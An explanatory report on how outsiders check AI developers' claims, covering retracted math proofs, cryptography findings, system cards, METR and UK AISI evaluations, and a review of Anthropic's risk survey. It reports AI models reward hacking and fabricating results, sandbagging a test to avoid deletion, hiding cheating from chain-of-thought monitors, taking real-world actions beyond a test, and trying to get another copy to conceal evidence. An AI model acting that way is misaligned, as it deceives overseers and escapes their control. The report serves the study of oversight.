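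On 7 October, less than 24 hours after their release, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI posted an explanation with each one. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof and in others to correct a statement or clarify an assumption, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said that the company welcomed scrutiny and that the process was iterative, as with other research manuscripts.

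None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean checks catch errors, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals and more than half of all the manuscripts had none.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread through a large release. Another manuscript gave a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, a famous question that grew out of Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues pointed out that the proof depended on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. Checking the theorem therefore required checking those results as well as the manuscript.

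Published proofs mostly let outsiders check the mathematics, while OpenAI's capability claim was about the model. The company said the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. It also said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which would make its rate of full or partial success about 9%. A proof can't confirm either figure. To check the success rate, outsiders would need the full list of problems and the failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offered summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found that only those ten had prompts.

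Even so, the release is strong evidence of what the model can do. A company can't fake a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had been able to prove. Few people would now doubt that the model is extremely good at mathematics, and outsiders could establish this without using it.

Checking the remaining manuscripts will take a great deal of expert time. OpenAI has largely left this work to others, though it has promised to pay for workshops and conferences about major AI results. A campaign group of professional mathematicians replied that nobody had asked for the results, called the mass release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company. 金融界 reported that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, reposted the statement. Whatever the results are worth, a model can produce hundreds of papers much faster than specialists can read them. Without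 complete Lean proofs, publication may only shift the backlog of unchecked work from the company to the journals.

### Correct but not new

A year earlier, outsiders had caught OpenAI in a different kind of mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed those problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that OpenAI's researchers then deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had found existing papers.

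Lean would not have helped here, because Weil's claim could be false even if every solution were correct and formalized. Whether a result is new depends on what other people have already published, so the best checker is usually a specialist who knows the literature. Bloom could check the claim without access to GPT-5 or OpenAI's records because Weil had said publicly which problems he meant.

The episode still shows how an impressive claim can go wrong, though the 2026 results make clear that it no longer reflects what AI can do in mathematics. Finding forgotten solutions in the literature is useful, as Tao and others said at the time, but it is a different ability from solving the problems.

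Mathematicians have also objected to how OpenAI presents results that it considers correct. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quoted the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio, who wanted the company held to "the same academic standards that we are." OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting those standards, and it planned small updates to the paper. Specialists can raise objections like these because they can read the text, and a company can hardly dismiss them by citing confidential data.

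### Discoveries in cryptography

Some discoveries are hard to make but easy to check. Anthropic announced one in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* on 16 October 2026. Widely used American encryption standards rely on particular elliptic curves, which are equations with properties that make certain calculations hard to reverse. The National Security Agency had supplied a "seed" number for each curve. Anyone could run the seed through a published formula and confirm that it produced the curve, but the agency hadn't explained where the seeds came from. Some people suspected it had picked them to create a secret weakness.

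An internal Claude model worked out the answer in under half an hour, according to Anthropic. The seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator initialized from the computer's clock. People had previously searched for a joke phrase that an agency employee remembered using.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. He didn't need the model to do this, because running the proposed generator with the proposed clock time shows whether it produces the published seed.

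A coincidental match is practically impossible. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possibilities. Even if somebody tried 2⁸⁰ (about a trillion trillion) combinations of generators and clock times, the chance of matching a given seed by luck would be 2⁸⁰/2¹⁶⁰, or about one in a trillion trillion. The match therefore shows where the seed came from. It also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, though in principle someone could have rerun the generator until it gave a curve they liked.

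On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is supposed to stay secure even against quantum computers. Their results were harder to interpret. One paper describes a new attack, and three support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic supplied proofs checked in Lean.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, but much more slowly than an exponential like 2ⁿ. Cryptographers want attacks to take exponential time, so the affected problems are less suitable for encryption. But even with a proof that the algorithm works, a bank can't tell whether its encryption is safe without knowing whether the attack applies to the exact systems it uses and how large a quantum computer the attack would need.

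An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards for encryption and signatures that resist quantum computers. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

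The panel's assessment is dated November and Anthropic published on November 30, so the panel's members had probably seen the work beforehand. That was sensible, because if the attack had broken the standards, publishing it before anyone had assessed the damage could have been very harmful. Other cryptographers can now read the papers and the assessment, and object if they think the panel was too relaxed.

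Outside experts can't check a separate set of discoveries, which concern cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that week that these unpublished findings were distinct from Anthropic's work, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings led American officials to urge a faster switch to new systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". There may be an excellent reason for the secrecy, but for now everyone else has to decide how much to spend on a faster switch based on how much they trust the officials.

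### What a system card lets a reader check

Most system cards put readers in a similar but less extreme position. A card might report that a model scored 60% on a private set of virology questions. Readers can't see the questions or run them, and the tested model may have had its safeguards switched off, unlike the one on sale. They can only judge whether the developer has described the test well enough for the result to be meaningful, and whether the developer's conclusion follows.

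In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed the standard with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included a three-page template that developers could fill in.

Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test is meant to measure and gives a sample question. It reports the number of questions, how it graded the answers, which version of the model it tested and whether the safeguards were on. It gives the uncertainty in the score, compares the model's results with people's and describes who those people were. It also states what result would have changed its conclusion about the risk.

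The virology example shows why these details are needed. Suppose the developer adds that human experts scored 55%. If the test had 50 questions, the model's 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so its lead could easily be luck. If the "experts" were biology students with ten minutes per question, the scores are weak evidence of how the model compares with specialists. If the developer never said what score would be worrying, it can call 60% reassuring now and still say the same of 80% next year.

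A developer could satisfy every item in STREAM and still report a false number. STREAM is a standard for reporting, so it can't replace a rerun or an inspection of the logs, but it would make evasion easier to spot. When a card omits the number of questions or the human comparison, readers can ask for that specific item, and the developer has to supply it or explain why it won't. The number of questions is safe to publish even when the questions themselves, such as a detailed one about making a pathogen, are too dangerous to print.

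Safety claims are harder for readers to check when a developer relies on the model's chain of thought to catch bad behavior, because this works only if the reasoning reliably reveals that behavior. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide the plan and kept cheating.

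An outsider would therefore want to know whether a developer had trained a model's reasoning to look good, even by accident, which a polished excerpt in a system card can't show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from several leading AI companies, recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning and publish the results in system cards. The results would be useful, especially if developers also disclosed how they had trained the reasoning. But many companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so ordinary users would struggle to check the results.

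### Missing and late reports

A missing report is the easiest thing for an outsider to notice. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). TechCrunch pointed this out on 3 April in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, replied that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a card when it made the model generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety.

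The model's experimental status meant little to the people using it, because an experimental model can give dangerous help as easily as a finished one, and Google was letting the public use this one. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Peter Wildeford, who had complained about companies evaluating their own models, called the card very sparse and objected that it was weeks late. Google published a more detailed report at the end of the month.

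The complaint continued in August 2025, when Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a pledge it and other companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about their safety testing. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

OpenAI gave a different reason for launching GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get one. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But OpenAI itself decided which models were important enough to need a system card, and outsiders could dispute the decision only because GPT-4.1 was on sale.

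Journalists could count the days in these cases because each model had a public launch date. When a company uses a new model only internally, journalists have no date to count from.

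## Testing unreleased models with vetted access

Outsiders can test a model before launch only if its developer gives them vetted access. Developers have done so since at least 2023, and the testers have mostly agreed with the developers' own judgements. This agreement is often weaker evidence than it seems, because testers usually have little time and rely heavily on what the developer tells them.

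### An evaluation from start to finish

Before METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, the two organizations agreed that METR would assess, without pay, how well the model could do AI research and development (AI R&D). Other agreements are more restrictive. For example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that bars the signer from sharing confidential information.

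The developer then supplies the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual guardrails. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought and provided a guide to setting up Codex for outside tests.

The developer may still be changing the model when researchers test it. METR (2026) made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September and published them on 9 November. In another report, METR called the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that the model wasn't finished.

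METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran a small number of tests. In one, Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A third tests how well the model reasons about conceptual arguments.

But these tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic. The company provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI R&D. This was a sensible use of ten days, since METR could hardly have run that many benchmarks itself. But if Anthropic had made a mistake in those scores, METR would probably have repeated it.

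The last step is writing the report. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. OpenAI had stronger rights over the Sol report, including a legal right to block some conclusions.

### Model, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complained that there was no common way to describe what evaluators get. They proposed treating access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate dimensions, since a tester might have plenty of one and very little of another.

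One classification divides access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. This can still reveal much more than an ordinary account would, because the developer may switch off its filters, show the chain of thought or supply a "helpful-only" version that it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

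Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. It may also let the tester fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out, so it gives a better idea of the worst the model could do.

White-box access lets testers examine and change the model's internal activity, which can reveal dangerous abilities or hidden behavior that questioning would miss. It also carries the greatest risk that someone could steal or copy the model. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work on it remotely.

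Information makes the results easier to interpret. Charnock and colleagues list four types:

- Training data helps testers guess what the model may have learned and where to look for it.
- Deployment settings, such as the tools and instructions that come with the product, show what the model will be able to do in practice.
- Internal test results let testers compare their findings with the company's and notice blind spots.
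- Details of the safeguards help them find weaknesses to test.

A company can share each type of information in more or less depth. For internal tests, it might only confirm that its results agree with the evaluator's, or it might hand over full reports and transcripts. The transcripts let the evaluator find out whether the company ran its tests badly, instead of having to trust the company's confirmation.

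The third dimension, time, limits how much testers can do with the other two. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had half that with Mythos 5.1, while Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a long test, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply.

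Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than the last. They suggest AL3, which gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for a very large jump in capability or when the decision to release the model depends on the result.

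### Why log-probabilities reduce noise

Log-probabilities are one of the simplest benefits of grey-box access. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these numbers. Log-probabilities show researchers how likely the model was to pick other tokens, which they can't see from the answer alone.

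Suppose a test has four multiple-choice questions, and the model's chances of choosing the right letter are 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, an average of 50%. A tester who marks one answer per question will get a score of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% more than half the time. A tester who can see the log-probabilities of the right letters (−0.11, −0.51, −1.20 and −1.61) can convert them into probabilities and average them, which gives 50% every time.

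On a larger test, the score still depends on which questions the testers happened to choose. If they draw 100 questions at random from a large pool with the same mix of difficulty, pass-or-fail marking gives a standard error of 5 percentage points:

√(0.25/100) = 0.05

The 0.25 is the variance for a single question. Of this, 0.175 comes from the model's luck in picking an answer and 0.075 from differences between the questions. Log-probabilities remove the first part:

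√(0.075/100) ≈ 0.027

The standard error falls to 2.7 points. With pass-or-fail marking, the testers would need about 333 questions to do as well.

The gain from seeing log-probabilities can be larger when a dangerous answer is rare. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving that answer, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can see the answer's log-probability, −6.9, can calculate the chance without repeated sampling.

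Log-probabilities are most useful when the right answer is short and fixed. If a model reasons for several pages first, the probability of the right answer may differ each time, so the tester still has to run it repeatedly. A long programming task has no single right token whose probability the tester can look up. Developers also have a reason to be careful about sharing log-probabilities, because they can help outsiders work out a model's size and architecture. METR's list of what OpenAI supplied for Sol doesn't include them.

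### Who gets access now

Developers currently offer roughly five tiers of access:

| Tier | What the tester gets | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Released models with their safeguards on | Almost anyone who can pay |
| Researcher programs | Usually free or cheaper use of the same models | Researchers whose applications the developer accepts |
| Trusted access | Released models with fewer restrictions, for example in biology or cybersecurity | Vetted people and organizations, as with Mythos 5.1 |
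| Early access | Unreleased models for days or weeks, sometimes with reasoning and internal information | Mainly METR, Apollo Research and government institutes |
| Embedded work | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would have | A METR team at Anthropic |

The largest jump for most academics would be from the second tier to the fourth. A researcher program may save them money, but it usually doesn't give them access to a model before the public gets it. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out that companies have mostly given early access voluntarily. Companies can therefore choose a few organizations they already know.

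The embedded tier is new. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company said it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and that of its own staff.

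EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. It also cited Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is weak on repeatability, because an academic who doubts METR's findings can't enter the same offices and examine the same systems.

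### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

METR's list of model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. It tested the models confidentially and later said this was not an audit. The caveat was fair, since the team tested what the two models could do but didn't examine the companies that made them.

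By September 2026 the list had 15 entries. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. For the other three, it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

OpenAI gave METR more information when METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI filled in an assurance checklist, a set of statements about the model that METR couldn't establish through testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This attestation makes it less likely that METR missed something OpenAI already knew about, but METR had to trust that it was true.

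METR considered whether GPT-5 could automate AI research, survive on its own outside human control or sabotage its developer. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* summarizes METR's conclusion that the model didn't pose catastrophic risks in any of these ways. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for a 50% success rate. The estimate gave the public an outside measurement, but the evaluation found nothing that contradicted OpenAI's account.

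Three months later, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. In 2025, the model's abilities still fell within the range METR's tasks could measure.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

That was no longer true for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, partly because of the model's frequent reward hacking, which METR calls cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

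METR had already had to halve its estimate for GPT-5.4 because of cheating. For Sol, the choice of how to count it made the result almost meaningless:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

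METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI R&D, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so this outside evaluation also depended partly on the developer's own results.

METR also judged that Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had made the stronger claim that Sol didn't reach even the lower High threshold. METR's judgement was compatible with that claim but didn't confirm it, because a model can reach High without reaching Critical.

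R&D World reported that OpenAI's own system card acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." METR added a comparison with other models and showed that the cheating could ruin a measurement.

METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed incidents during internal use and told METR about them, including attempts by the model to have another copy conceal evidence. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably catch something worse. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they may have learned not to get caught. METR wrote that a standard pre-release test couldn't determine whether they had, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems. The need for such access is a good argument for embedded work.

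METR (2026) had 10 business days and five tasks for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September. It asked whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it hadn't tried to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

In its system card, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace the company's researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", but didn't credit the testers with any new finding about AI R&D. METR had said that the purpose of its work wasn't to check Anthropic's threshold judgement, though a reader might take Anthropic's wording to mean that it had done so.

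In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR (2026) reported that it couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's abilities from these tasks. It thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, in part because the model still misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

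### What government testers caught

UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October.

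This is the clearest case here of outsiders finding something important before the developer reported it. The finding came from testing an existing model with special permissions, which shows that vetted access can remain useful after launch. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The test was also a mistake, since the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which it no longer does as standard.

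An earlier UK AISI test of Claude Mythos Preview showed why testers want to read a model's reasoning. UK AISI gave the model a history in which the model had already reasoned about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and visible actions disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. UK AISI didn't know why. A tester who saw only the finished work might have thought it was harmless.

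### What a test can certify

Before it took its current name in February 2025, UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe. It thought such tests could check companies' claims, find weaknesses and encourage developers to improve their safeguards.

The main difficulty is elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. The institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

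UK AISI planned three tiers of testing. The first is automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, the institute spends one to two weeks on more careful manual testing. The third tier is the deepest and can take several weeks. It can include experts attacking the model and studies of whether people do a task better with its help. A tester with a ten-day window could finish the first tier and perhaps the second, but probably not the third.

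Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a tester receives.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
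- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it looks at risks across the whole company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less on trust and to examine more of the company's systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

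The paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now. METR's evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 seem close to AAL-1, since they assessed one model at a time and relied on Anthropic for much of the evidence. The embedded team should be able to get closer to AAL-2. Its first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more internal information, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

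A high assurance level would also be temporary. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it applies, and to expire when those conditions change. METR did something similar with Mythos 5.2 when it published its September observations in November and told readers to consult its newer assessment for a broader picture.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a long test with good access may give misleading results if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

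Good behavior is much weaker evidence when a model often says it may be in a test. If a model behaves well in all 100 test cases but mentions the possibility of a test in 96, only four cases remain in which it didn't voice the suspicion. A model that misbehaves half the time when it suspects nothing would still behave well in all four about one time in 16. The four cases may also be unusual in some way, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

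The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behavior in nearly every case, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave the same way. To measure the suspicion's effect, testers need to compare the model's behavior with and without it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), argued that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of whether its models behaved better or worse when they were aware of being tested, or by how much. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to score transcripts from its own behavioral tests. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Without an estimate of the effect, readers can't tell how far to discount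 the test results.

During a test, a model might behave unusually well if it infers that someone is watching, or recklessly if it treats the scenario as unreal. It might also hide an ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

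A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence that it *can* do something less than it weakens other evidence, since a success shows the ability either way. Unfortunately, the most important safety claims often depend on failures or good behavior.

Vetted testers can often spot the problem in the model's reasoning, but this may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the paper behind UK AISI's post, tracked the properties that let people catch a model doing something undesirable. It found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

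## Reviewing a developer's judgement that a threshold has not been reached

A developer uses several kinds of evidence to argue that its model is below a threshold, and the argument can be weak even if every result in it is accurate. Outsiders can review it much as referees review a scientific paper. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way since October 2025, and in May and November 2026 it disagreed with the company about something important.

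In a February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might lead to a catastrophe by automating R&D in some field. It argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understands that field best, and concluded that the risk from automated R&D in any field was very low.

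A reviewer has to check every step of the developer's argument. The evidence about the researcher's job might be wrong, or too weak to rule much out. AI research might not be the first field that models automate. A model might also pose a serious risk before it can replace a researcher, when it could still be below the threshold.

### How METR reviews a risk report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, rates each of Anthropic's main claims on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim after considering other evidence. METR also grades the problems it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty, and a critical issue would probably lead METR to reject the conclusion.

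Rating an argument separately from its conclusion is useful because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. With only one overall grade to give, METR would have had to approve an argument it found weak or reject a conclusion it believed.

Anthropic had gradually given METR more material to work with. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two earlier models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text. For the May review, Anthropic also supplied evidence that wasn't in its report, including the questions from a staff survey.

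The May review took about two months. METR received the extra documents on 6 March and could discuss them with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. This gave Anthropic time to correct misunderstandings and METR time to ask for facts that were unavailable to the public. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed the critical review to appear without redactions.

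### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness.

The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. METR considered this a significant issue, and it's hard to see how Anthropic could have rebutted the criticism. A 45% chance that a model can replace researchers is not a very low risk, so the conclusion would have remained uncertain even if every employee had chosen the lowest answer.

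Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer at first. It then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

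METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this employee "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one hadn't answered. Readers could have learned of the five higher answers from the system card, but only someone with access to the correspondence could have caught the miscount.

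The follow-up may also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. An employee might give a more reassuring answer in a direct conversation with a colleague than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Questioning some of the other 11 too would have been fairer, since they could also have misunderstood the threshold.

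The survey's wording was a smaller problem. Its title referred to ASL-4, the AI Safety Level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and employees read in its opening that their answers would be one of the main inputs. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might encourage people to understate what the model could do.

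METR called the sample size a minor issue too. Even if the 16 employees had been a random sample and all of them had firmly said no, the survey would have been compatible with roughly one in six of the whole staff thinking the model had reached the threshold. If 17% thought so, the chance of picking 16 people who didn't would be 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%. A bigger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if most employees were wrong about the model. METR doubted that employees could judge this well, because its own randomized trials had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers about AI's effect on people's work.

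METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms used computing power.

METR published its original review together with an updated one. The update assumed that Anthropic would respond with only a narrow correction, revising its report to make clear that one employee had never directly answered. On that assumption, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one. It kept its objections to the answer options and the reasoning, and still found the evidence inadequate.

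METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without that evidence.

Months of public use can't reassure anyone about a model the company keeps internal, and they come too late to inform the decision to release a model. The review explicitly did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

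### A threshold defined by speed

METR's other main objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Models might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic would still need its researchers, but dangerous abilities could arrive much sooner.

Anthropic's newer threshold covers this possibility because it concerns the speed of progress. The company calls it "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version in the safety policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

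- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- The speedup is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The words "expects" and "plausibly" make the threshold easier to reach, which is sensible for an early warning, but comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate makes it harder to reach. Suppose the pace is now 1.9 times the earlier average, but Anthropic once sustained a pace 20% above that average without much help from AI. The relevant ratio would then be 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6.

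On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, noted that the company rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests were saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software.

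In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

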